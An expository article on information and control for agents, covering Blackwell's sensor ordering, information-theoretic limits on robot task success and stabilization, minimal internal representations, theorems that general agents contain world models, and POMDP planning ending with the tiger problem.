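
Suppose the designer can choose between two signs for the fork, one right 90% of the time and one right 80% of the time. An agent with the 90% sign can imitate the 80% sign by reversing each reading with probability 1/8. The altered reading is then right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, whichever road is good. So the agent can do at least as well with the 90% sign, whatever its goal.

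Statisticians call this garbling: altering a sensor's readings, perhaps at random, by a rule that does not depend on the state. Let P be a table with a row for each state and a column for each reading, giving the probability of each reading in each state. A sensor with table Q is a garbling of P if Q = PG, where G gives the probability that each old reading becomes each new one. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved that two conditions are equivalent:

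- Q is a garbling of P.
- For every distribution over states, and every reward that depends on the state and the agent's action, the agent can expect at least as much reward with P as with Q.

The imitation argument proves that garbling implies the condition on rewards. The converse means that if P cannot imitate Q, then Q is the better sensor for at least one goal. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes the converse as much harder to prove.

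To test whether P is better for every goal, it is enough to vary the reward and keep one distribution in which every state is possible. This is because doubling a state's relative probability has the same effect on the agent's best action as doubling every reward in that state (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014, *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*).

### Sensors that only a goal can rank

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in any cell of a two-by-two grid. It can have a left-right sensor, which reports its column, or an up-down sensor, which reports its row. Its chance of success depends on what it has to do:

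| Goal | With the left-right sensor | With the up-down sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Name the column | 1 | 0.5 |
| Name the row | 0.5 | 1 |
| Name the cell | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither sensor is a garbling of the other. The left-right sensor gives the same reading in both cells of a column, so altering its readings cannot distinguish up from down. Without a goal, the designer has no basis for calling either sensor better.

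Roboticists make similar comparisons with the sensor lattice. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) explains that LaValle orders noiseless sensors by how they partition the states into groups. One sensor ranks above another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. The finer sensor can then simulate the coarser one (*Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation*, 2022), because the agent can look up which coarse reading goes with each fine one. This lookup is a garbling with no randomness.

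In a lattice, any two sensors have a weakest sensor that can simulate both and a strongest sensor that both can simulate. For the two grid sensors, the weakest sensor that can simulate both reports the exact cell, and the strongest sensor that both can simulate is the null sensor. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that noisy sensors do not form a lattice under Blackwell's order if there are more than two states, so two noisy sensors may have no single weakest sensor that is at least as good as both.

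Zhang and Shell extend the lattice to noisy sensors by letting the groups overlap. They compare sensors only by which readings are possible, because they want plans that are guaranteed to work. Suppose a sensor always reads "1 or 2" in cells 1 and 2, and an improved version sometimes reads "1" in cell 1. The improved sensor doesn't let the agent guarantee anything more, because the agent must still be able to succeed after reading "1 or 2". The improved sensor is better under Blackwell's order, because the extra readings can raise the agent's average success.

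*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) compares Blackwell's order with Lehmann's, which covers only problems where higher actions are worth more in higher states, such as choosing how hard to brake at different levels of danger. A designer with this kind of goal can rank more pairs of sensors with Lehmann's order than with Blackwell's.

Sensors can be ranked by how much information they provide about the state. The entropy of a distribution with probabilities pᵢ is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely cells have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information between a sensor and the state is the average amount by which a reading reduces this entropy. It is 1 bit for each of the grid sensors, so this measure ranks them equally.

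Garbling never increases mutual information, but a sensor with more of it can still be worse for a particular goal. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a machine that is sound, leaking or overheating. The agent succeeds if it closes a valve when the machine is leaking or starts a fan when it is overheating. If the machine is sound, nothing the agent does earns a reward. Two sensors show a green or red light, with these chances of green:

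| | Sound (3/8) | Leaking (3/8) | Overheating (1/4) | Mutual information | Best chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.31 bits | 1/2 |
| Sensor B | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.66 bits | 3/8 |

With either sensor, the agent can close the valve on green and start the fan on red. Sensor B provides twice as much information, but much of it is about whether the machine is sound, which doesn't help with this goal. Sensor A is more likely to show green when the machine is leaking, so an agent using it is more likely to close the valve when it should.

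### An upper bound for a particular task

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, use mutual information to limit success at a given task. They combine it with the blind reward, the most an agent can expect if it chooses its action without a reading:

R⊥ = maxₐ E[r(s, a)].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is over the states the agent might be in. The blind reward depends on the task but not on the sensor. If one action works in almost every state, the blind reward is close to 1, and even a poor sensor may be good enough.

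The theorem also needs a measure of how far one success rate p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. If I is the mutual information between the reading and the state, then for a task with one decision, the best expected reward R* satisfies

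R* ≤ τ, where τ is the largest p for which D(p‖R⊥) ≤ I.

Majumdar and colleagues call τ the task-relevant information potential.

The bound comes from comparing the real world with a hypothetical one in which each reading is just as common but is independent of the state. No policy in the hypothetical world can expect more than the blind reward, R⊥. The KL divergence between the two worlds, taken over states and readings together, equals I. The divergence between a policy's results in the two worlds is therefore at most I, so a sensor that provides little information cannot raise the expected reward far above R⊥. When the sensor provides no information, τ equals R⊥.

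### One prize and four doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and the agent can open one. A noiseless sensor shows whether the prize is behind doors 1 and 2 or doors 3 and 4. The blind reward is 0.25. With the sensor, the agent still has to guess between two doors, so R* is 0.5.

The sensor provides 1 bit. Since D(0.81‖0.25) is almost exactly 1, the bound is about 0.81, which is valid but well above what the agent can achieve.

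A different sensor with the same mutual information, about 1 bit, does reach 0.81. Suppose it names the correct door 81% of the time and otherwise names one of the three wrong doors at random. An agent that opens the named door then wins with probability 0.81. Any valid bound that uses only the blind reward and the mutual information must cover both sensors, so it cannot be lower than 0.81 for either.

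To get a lower bound, the designer has to measure information differently. The theorem still holds if the divergence is

D_f(p‖q) = q f(p/q) + (1 − q) f((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0, provided the designer uses the same f to measure the sensor's information. The KL divergence is the case f(x) = x log₂ x. For the noiseless door sensor, three choices of f give these results:

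| f(x) | Information from the sensor | Upper bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| x log₂ x (KL) | 1 | 0.81 |
| (x − 1)² (Pearson chi-squared) | 1 | 0.68 |
| x − 2 if x is above 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last function gives the exact answer because a reading from this sensor at most doubles the probability of any door, and so at most doubles the chance of winning. The function also gives 0.81 for the sensor that outputs a door. It suits these two sensors, but a designer with a different task may have to search for a good f.

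Mutual information has a similar weakness in bandit problems, where an agent tries several options to find the best one. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* (2025) proves that, in some of these problems, no bound based on mutual information alone can be tight for every learning method. One method can achieve the best possible chance of success while gathering less information than another.

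### Three robot tasks

For tasks with several decisions, Majumdar and colleagues apply the theorem at each step, working backward from the last. They tested the method on three simulated tasks.

In the lava task, a robot moves along a row of cells with a goal in one cell and lava at one end. At each of five steps, it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. The robot does well without a sensor, earning 3.425 on average, because moving left, right and right again leads to the goal from every possible start. With a sensor that reports cells at random, the upper bound on reward is 3.5. A sensor that always reported the correct cell would raise the best possible reward only to 4.1.

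The task is small enough to solve exactly, so Majumdar and colleagues could compare their bound with the true optimum at many noise levels. The f that gave the lowest bound varied with the sensor's accuracy. Each bound took about 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with about 20 seconds for the exact solution.

In the catching task, a robot has to stay under a falling ball that may drift left or right, so no plan works well without sensing. The robot gets noisy readings of the ball's position and velocity. With noiseless readings, a standard controller earned more than the upper bound for any policy using a sensor with noise at or above the reference level. This proves that such noise limits performance at this task, even though nobody had computed the best policy for either sensor.

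The third task used the same kind of argument to compare two depth sensors, which measure distances along 5 and 50 rays. The robot chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles and succeeds if it avoids a collision. A limit calculated from random samples shows, with 95% confidence, that no policy can succeed more than 79% of the time with 5 rays. A neural network using 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time, so the 50-ray sensor is better for this task.

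### Bounds that account for control

The multi-step bound can be very loose when the sensor is useful. It is based on the information the sensor would provide if the agent ignored its readings, but an agent that uses them usually keeps the state within a smaller range, so each reading provides less information. Suppose a position and the sensor's error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 metres and 1 metre respectively. A reading then provides about 3.3 bits. If good control reduces the position's standard deviation to 1 metre, a reading from the same sensor provides only 0.5 bits.

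Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, take account of this effect. They work with costs instead of rewards, so their bound is a minimum cost that no policy can beat. For any β above zero, the best achievable cost J* satisfies

J* ≥ minᵤ F_β(u) − I/β, where F_β(u) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βJ(u))].

Here u is a fixed sequence of actions, J(u) is its random total cost, and I is a limit on the total information in the readings, measured with natural logarithms. F_β is a kind of average that gives low-cost runs more weight as β grows. With no information, the best bound equals the cost of the best blind plan.

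The next step is to check a proposed cost J for consistency. A policy with a cost of at most J must keep the state within a certain range, which limits the information its sensor can provide. That limit implies a minimum cost. If the minimum is higher than J, no policy can achieve J. The final bound is the value of J at which the minimum equals J.

Pacelli and Theodorou tested this bound on a linear problem with a known optimum. The bound was over half the optimal cost when the sensor error had a standard deviation of about 2, and over 80% when it was about 10. Without any control, the state in this problem has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so a sensor with an error of 10 is almost useless. The bound is therefore closest to the true cost when the agent could do nearly as well without the sensor.

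The other test was a simulated car that had to follow a figure of eight using readings of its position but not its heading. With accurate position readings, the bound was only about 10% of the cost of a good controller. That was still better than the bound that assumed no feedback, which was negative and so ruled out nothing.

For POMDPs, other upper bounds come from assuming that the agent will see more than it does. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) discusses two common versions, in which the agent learns the full state after its first action or learns each state one step late. In one example, the agent has to guess a hidden state and can wait before guessing. The true value is 0.5, but when later rewards count almost fully, the bounds are about 1 and 0.8, because both are calculated as if waiting helped the agent learn the state. The paper develops tighter bounds.

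### How much disorder a measurement can remove

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that does not depend on a reward. It concerns how far an agent can reduce the entropy of the state, for example by bringing an object from an unknown position to a known one. If the agent takes a reading and then acts once,

reduction with sensor ≤ largest blind reduction + I.

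Each bit of measurement therefore removes at most one bit of disorder beyond what blind control can remove.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, neither action makes the switch's position less uncertain. With a perfect sensor, the agent can flip the switch only when it is on, which always leaves it off and removes the full bit of entropy. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information about the position. Flipping the switch only when the sensor reads "on" then leaves it off with probability 0.9, which removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

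The same calculation applies to the robot in the ten-cell corridor. Its starting position has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and moving left nine times removes all of it without a sensor. On a ring of ten cells, moving without a sensor removes none of this entropy, so the robot needs a reading that provides all 3.3 bits to be sure of ending in a chosen cell.

"Blind" has to cover more than the actual starting distribution, as Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, make clear. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four cells, and the agent can pull one of two levers:

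| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell after lever A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cell after lever B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without a sensor, either lever reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. With a one-bit sensor that separates cells 1 and 2 from cells 3 and 4, the agent can bring the object to cell 1 every time, which removes all 2 bits. The one-bit sensor therefore removes an extra 1.5 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because its blind term is the largest reduction possible without a sensor from any starting distribution. For example, lever A alone would remove 1 bit if the object started in cell 1 or 2 with equal probability.

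An agent can also waste information. Suppose it tries to move an object to position zero by subtracting a sensor's reading of the position, and the reading's error varies as much as the position does. If both are normally distributed, the reading provides half a bit of information about the position. Subtracting the full reading replaces the original uncertainty with an equal amount of sensor error, so the entropy does not fall. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance and lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most that the theorem allows.

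Low entropy does not guarantee success, because an object that is certain to be in the wrong cell has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of costs.

### Keeping an unstable system under control

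Some systems, such as a balanced pole, move away from the goal unless the agent keeps correcting them. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues study the lowest rate of feedback, in bits per unit of time, that can stabilize such a system. For linear systems, the data-rate theorem gives this rate.

In a simple example, each step multiplies a system's state by 1.5 and then adds a disturbance of at most 1 in either direction. The agent's only reading is whether the state is positive or negative, which is one bit. The agent starts out knowing that the state lies between −4 and 4. If the reading is positive, the state is between 0 and 4, and the next step would stretch that range to between 0 and 6. The agent subtracts 3, which leaves a range from −3 to 3, and the disturbance widens it to between −4 and 4 again. If the agent does this at every step, adding 3 instead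 when the reading is negative, the state always stays within 4 of zero.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for a system with one variable. If each step multiplies the state by a, and a is at least 1, the sensor needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 different readings, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. A system with a = 3 therefore needs four readings, or 2 bits per step. With three readings, the sensor would divide the range of possible states by 3, the system would multiply it by 3, and the disturbance would then widen it.

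The rule also covers many kinds of disturbance that have no maximum size. Fixed reading ranges would eventually fail under these, because a large enough disturbance would carry the state far outside them. Kostina and colleagues solve this by occasionally using a reading to check whether the state is still in the expected range. If it is not, the sensor and the agent widen the range until it contains the state. The agent needs memory for this, because the meaning of each reading depends on the earlier ones.

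For linear systems with several variables, Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, quote a formula by Nair and Evans. The average rate R, in bits per step, must satisfy

R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|,

where the ηᵢ are the eigenvalues of size 1 or more, the factors by which the unstable parts of the system grow. If three parts change by factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 at each step, the agent needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The shrinking part adds nothing to the total. Touchette and Lloyd's limit leads to the same kind of accounting, because stretching the state by a factor of a adds log₂ a bits of entropy that the agent has to remove.

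A sensor can exceed the required rate and still be inadequate. The theorem assumes that the designer has full access to the state and can choose what each reading encodes. If a sensor only measures quantities that an unstable part of the system never affects, no number of bits will be enough to stabilize that part. The cart's velocity sensor has this problem because the cart's position doesn't affect its readings. The theorem is also less simple for nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in these systems, stabilizing the state at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilizing it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems.

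### A correct sensor model and a fixed task

To compute any of these limits, an engineer has to know how the sensor behaves. If the real sensor is less noisy than the engineer's model, an agent may exceed the computed limit. If it is noisier, the limit still holds but overstates how useful the sensor is. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching a family of possible sensor models for the one with the lowest limit. That limit would cap the performance an agent could guarantee across the whole family. To be sure a limit holds for the real sensor, the engineer would need the highest one in the family.

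Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the agent makes the best use of each sensor. Bertschinger and Rauh point out that to do this, the agent must know or estimate the sensor's error rates and the probabilities of the states. An agent that thinks the 90% sign is usually wrong will take the opposite road and survive only 10% of the time. It would do better with the 80% sign if it understood that sign correctly.

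The bound by Majumdar and colleagues applies to one task at a time. The noiseless door sensor allows only a 50% chance of finding the prize, but it is perfect for the task of identifying which pair of doors hides it. Likewise, the result for the depth sensors applies to one distribution of obstacles and one set of paths, and the 5-ray sensor might be good enough in a room with wider gaps.

Blackwell's order covers every reward that depends on the state and the agent's action, but not goals that require the agent to stay ignorant of a fact. Zhang and Shell point out that a sensor that collects more information is not always better for such goals. For example, if a care robot has to detect falls without learning who is in the room, a pressure sensor in the floor may be suitable where a camera is not. The robot could garble the camera's images after receiving them, but it would already have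 the information it was supposed to avoid.

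## How much of the world an agent must represent to reach its goals

An agent that tracks its full information state keeps every fact about the present state that its history supports. Most goals require far less. The robot without a sensor can reach cell 1 of the ten-cell corridor by moving left repeatedly, and if nothing requires it to stop, it doesn't have to remember anything. How much an agent must represent depends mainly on whether it has one goal or many. With one fixed goal, two or three internal states may be enough. An agent that does well at every goal in a large enough set must represent more, because anyone who can see which actions it chooses for which goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities.

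### Merging histories

Sakcak and colleagues start from an agent that remembers its whole history, and ask how many histories it could treat as the same. A rule that sorts histories into groups is sufficient if the agent can always work out the next group from the current group, the next action and the next reading. With κ(η) for the group that contains history η, the condition is

if κ(η) = κ(η′), then κ(η, u, y) = κ(η′, u, y) for every action u and reading y.

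An agent with a sufficient rule for grouping histories can forget its history and keep only the current group. Information states and belief states are both sufficient. A rule that puts every history in one group is also sufficient, but it is useless for most tasks. The designer therefore starts with the distinctions the task requires and adds only those the agent needs to keep its current group up to date.

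One example is a ring-shaped room that red and green gates divide into regions, each with one gate of each colour. An observer sees only the colours of the gates a robot crosses, and must report whether the robot has always moved in the same direction around the ring. If the robot never turns back, it enters each region through one colour and leaves through the other, so the colours alternate. If it does turn back, it crosses the same gate twice in a row, so a colour repeats.

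The task itself requires only two groups, "same way so far" and "has turned back", but these are not sufficient. The histories "red, green" and "red, green, red" both belong to the first group. If the next gate is green, the robot with the shorter history has turned back and the other has not. The observer needs four groups:

- no gate crossed yet;
- same way so far, last gate red;
- same way so far, last gate green;
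- has turned back.

For a task like this one, the smallest sufficient grouping of histories is unique, apart from the names of the groups. Two histories can share a group only if the correct answers after both would be the same for every possible sequence of future actions and readings, and the task alone determines which histories meet this condition.

Predicting every reading the sensor could give is a more demanding task. Sakcak and colleagues connect it to work by Rivest and Schapire in the 1990s, which describes an environment by the results of tests, each a list of actions followed by a predicted reading. In the four-cell corridor with the perfect sensor, the test "stay, then read 'end'" succeeds in cells 1 and 4, and the test "move right, then read 'end'" succeeds in cells 3 and 4. Together the two results identify the cell, so an agent could represent its position as two predictions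 about its own readings, without any concept of a cell.

### The smallest system for one goal

Suppose the robot in the ring now has to keep going the same way round, instead of being watched by someone else. It can move in two ways. In the first, it bounces around its region until it passes through the green gate, treating the red gate as a wall. In the second, the gates swap roles. Its policy is to use the first after crossing a red gate and the second after crossing a green one.

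This takes three internal states: no gate crossed yet, last gate red, and last gate green. The robot doesn't need a state for having turned back, because the policy never makes it turn back. It also doesn't need to represent how many regions there are, which one it is in, or whether it is going clockwise.

Sakcak and colleagues call an internal system minimal for a policy if merging any more of its states would change what the agent does. A different policy for the same goal may need fewer states. In their example, the robot can leave its first region by either gate. If the designer has it always aim for green first, "no gate crossed yet" calls for the same action as "last gate red", so the two states can merge. The robot then has two internal states and no longer has to see colours, since it only needs to switch its aim at each crossing. One state is not enough, because a robot that always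 aimed for green would go straight back through the gate it had just crossed. The two-state system is therefore minimal in the stricter sense of their 2022 paper, where a system is minimal sufficient if removing anything makes the task unsolvable. They have no general algorithm for finding the smallest system.

An agent that can recognize a goal may still need more internal states to reach it. Suppose the four-cell corridor has only a detector that fires in cell 3, and the agent may start anywhere. The groups "firing" and "not firing" are sufficient, since the next reading determines the next group. But with only these two groups, the agent must repeat the same action while the detector is silent. Always moving right fails from cell 4, and always moving left fails from cells 1 and 2. With one more internal state, the agent can move left once and then right until the detector fires, which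 works from every cell.

An agent that uses less memory may take a longer route to its goal. From cell 2, the agent takes three moves to reach a cell one move away. Sakcak and colleagues consider only whether a policy succeeds, and leave the trade-off between memory and efficiency to later work.

In another of their examples, a change of goal greatly increases how much the robot must represent, even though its movements stay the same. A robot starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor and can sense only whether a wall has blocked its last move. Each leg of the corridor is between 1 and 10 steps long. To reach the far end, the robot moves right until a wall blocks it, then up until a wall blocks it, then stops, which takes three internal states. If it must also report the length of each leg, it can make the same moves but has to count them, and it needs a different final state for each of the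 100 possible corridors. Sakcak and colleagues prove that no grouping coarser than the information state is sufficient for the robot to localize itself in such a corridor.

### The good regulator theorem

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, is narrower than the title. The title seems to conflict with the two-state robot, which goes round its ring with hardly any record of the ring. Conant and Ashby define a regulator as an agent that tries to keep some outcome as steady as possible, measured by the outcome's entropy. Under several strong assumptions, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy responds to each state of the system with one fixed action.

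Suppose a keeper must hold a reservoir's level steady. In wet weather, opening the gate keeps the level normal and shutting it makes the level high. In dry weather, opening the gate makes the level low and shutting it keeps the level normal. The best policy is to open the gate when it is wet and shut it when it is dry. A keeper who sometimes tossed a coin instead would make the level vary, which raises its entropy. Under the best policy, the gate's position matches the weather, and Conant and Ashby count this match as a model.

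Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the fixed response may be the same in every state. If the reservoir has an overflow that keeps the level normal whenever the gate is shut, the best policy is to leave the gate shut whatever the weather. Under the theorem, this policy also counts as a model, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The objection is sound, because the theorem rules out needless randomness, and a policy without randomness may still represent nothing.

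*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo et al., 2025) shows that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. The beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. The observer can, for example, read each internal state as the belief that the environment is in some state from which the agent will succeed. For the two-state robot in the ring, the internal state "aim for red" becomes the belief that the last gate was green. For a robot that always moves left, the only belief is that it is somewhere in the corridor. This version covers many more agents than the original theorem, but it sets no minimum on how much an agent must represent.

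### Either-or goals that reveal a model

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs a model of the world to do well at a wide enough range of goals. Their result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent agents can do without models because the world is its own best model. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, chooses actions without randomness, and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities.

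The agent receives its history and a goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach cell 4, then return to cell 1", or a choice among several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

To see how such an agent reveals a probability, suppose that a robot's wheels sometimes slip in the four-cell corridor. A move right from cell 2 reaches cell 3 with probability p, and otherwise leaves the robot in cell 2. A tester who wants to find p picks a number k and gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

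- move left first, then make 50 attempts at moving right from cell 2, of which at most k succeed;
- move right first, then make 50 such attempts, of which more than k succeed.

The robot can always return to cell 2 and has no time limit, so skill makes no difference to how many attempts succeed. Its only real choice is the first move, which commits it to one of the two options, and an agent that never errs picks the likelier one. If p is 0.7, the robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 34 and "at most k" from 35 onward. The tester divides 35 by 50 and gets 0.7. The tester can repeat this procedure for every transition in the environment without looking inside the robot or letting it finish a task.

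If p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two subgoals and the first move uses one, so a goal with 50 attempts has depth 101. If p is 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of zero, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Other depths and failure rates give these limits for p = 0.5:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
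|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate therefore still reveals the probability accurately if its goals are deep enough. The bound is loose for an agent that never makes mistakes. It switches within one success of the expected number, so 50 attempts give an error of at most 0.02.

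The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability below about 1.4%, it probably won't happen in 50 attempts, and an agent that treats it as impossible makes the same choices as one that knows the true probability. An agent therefore doesn't need to know about an accident that happens once in a thousand moves to achieve goals of depth 101.

Agents whose goals extend only one step ahead need no model. An agent in cell 2 that has to reach cell 3 on its next move only needs to know that moving right is at least as likely to work as any other action, not whether the chance is 90% or 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals doesn't narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

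### What the theorem requires and what it leaves open

The either-or goals are close to bets on a probability, so good choices reveal that probability. The proof uses only a small number of these goals for each transition. An agent that did well only on these goals would still contain the model, while one that handled ordinary tasks well but bet badly on counts of successes might not reveal it. The theorem is therefore strongest for agents that fully meet the definition of a general agent. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but they do not identify all of them.

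They also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the agents with the least experience and 0.032 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. The experiment shows that a tester can recover a model from an agent's choices alone. Because these agents planned with explicit models learned from their experience, it does not show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

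The theorem establishes that a fixed procedure can extract the model from an agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

To adapt to some changes in its environment, an agent must know more than the transition probabilities. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp switches on the fan or the fan switches on the lamp, so an agent can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which is true. If someone removes the lamp, however, the agent needs to know. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that agents that adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model.

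### An agent that sees nothing

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state, and they did not know what would follow without that assumption. In 2026, Cifuentes removed it, along with the assumption that the agent never acts at random.

The result is only moderately weaker if the agent can choose at random. With 50 attempts, p = 0.5 and no failures, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11. But the failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move has at least half the best achievable chance at every either-or goal, whatever p is. We therefore can't infer p from that agent's choices.

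Cifuentes also proves that the tester can use simpler goals if the agent sees the full state and does not randomize. The tester can offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.3, the agent does best by choosing two successes in a row over ten failures in a row, but ten failures over three successes. Those two choices alone show that p is between about 0.24 and 0.30.

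Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even if every state produces the same reading. Suppose the slipping robot has no sensor. It never knows when it is in cell 2, but if it moves at random, it will keep returning there and will sometimes move right. With no time limit, it makes all 50 attempts with probability 1, and each succeeds with probability p. No policy can do better, with or without a sensor. The best first move is therefore the same as before, and a robot that chooses well still reveals p.

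The proof is correct, but the robot could not have learned p from its own history. That history contains only its own actions, so the robot cannot distinguish a corridor where p is 0.7 from one where p is 0.2, and it follows the same policy in both. If k is 20, it should bet on more than 20 successes in the first corridor and on at most 20 in the second. If it always makes the same bet, it will fail more than 99.9% of the time in one of the two corridors. If it tosses a coin, it will fail half the time, which is the failure rate at which the theorem stops applying.

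A near-optimal robot without a sensor must therefore have got its knowledge of p from another source, such as its designer or a sensor it once had. The theorem can also be read as a limit on success, since a robot with neither a sensor nor such a source cannot be near-optimal at these goals in both corridors.

A robot might also act consistently on a false belief about p. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent does well by the standards of its own model, their procedure recovers that model. A robot that wrongly believed p was 0.7 would switch its bet at 35, just as it would if that belief were true.

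The result also assumes that the robot's reward does not shrink with time. After a successful move the robot is in cell 3 and has to find its way back, while after a slip it is still in cell 2, so runs with few successes tend to finish sooner. If the reward did shrink with time, the robot would favour "at most k" more than the probabilities alone justified, and it would switch before k reached the expected number of successes. The tester's estimate would then be too low. The size of the error would depend on the robot's sensor, which affects how quickly it can find cell 2. Cifuentes suggests that a time penalty could make the theorem false, but does not settle the question.

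### Goals worded in readings

Cifuentes defines goals in terms of states, so the robot can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The conclusion no longer holds if goals are defined only in terms of actions and readings. Without a sensor, the robot's reading never changes, so whether it achieves such a goal depends only on its actions. The same policy is then best whether p is 0.7 or 0.2, and a tester would learn nothing about p from studying that policy.

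Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities a tester could recover when the sensor shows only part of the state. However, for a goal defined in terms of actions and readings, the agent needs at most a model that predicts its own readings, because its chance of achieving the goal depends only on how likely each sequence of readings is, given its actions. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the readings, such as the cart's position when the only sensor measures velocity.

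A simple sensor can be enough to make the model include p again. Suppose the robot has only the detector in cell 3, and its moves to the left never slip. When the detector fires, the robot can move left into cell 2 and then try to move right, and the detector will fire again with probability p. The tester can ask for at most k, or more than k, repeat firings in 50 attempts. This goal is defined only by actions and readings, but a robot that is near-optimal at it reveals p as accurately as one that sees every cell.

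## How hidden states change goal-seeking behaviour

An agent that sees the full state can judge an action by the reward it brings and the state it leads to. If part of the state is hidden, an action can also be worth taking for what it reveals. At the fork with the 90% sign, reading the sign doesn't move the agent along either road, but it raises the agent's chance of survival from 50% to 90%. Such actions take time or effort, or add risk, so the agent has to work out when it knows enough to stop gathering information.

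### Planning over beliefs

In a POMDP, the agent can do this by planning a path through beliefs instead of states. Each action a leads from the current belief b to one of several new beliefs, depending on which observation o follows. If bₐₒ is the belief after a and o, the highest total reward the agent can expect, V(b), satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(bₐₒ) ].

The first sum is the expected immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of the beliefs the agent may hold next. An action that earns no reward and leaves the world unchanged can still be the best choice, because it may lead to beliefs from which the agent can do much better.

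V is convex, so its value at an average of several beliefs is never higher than the average of its values at those beliefs. If an action leaves the state unchanged, the average of the beliefs that could follow is the agent's current belief. If the agent's model is correct, the resulting observation therefore cannot lower its expected reward, apart from any reward given up to get the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the intuition that a very uncertain agent cannot choose actions that suit the true state.

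### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use in their 1998 paper. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and at first either arrangement is equally likely. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door to the prize and −100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly reports the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, a new round begins with the tiger behind a random door.

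If the door that looks safer is safe with probability p, opening it earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average. Leaving out the cost of listening, this gives:

| Reports so far | Chance that the door is safe | Expected reward from opening it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | −45 |
| one | 85% | −6.5 |
| two that agree | 97.0% | +6.7 |
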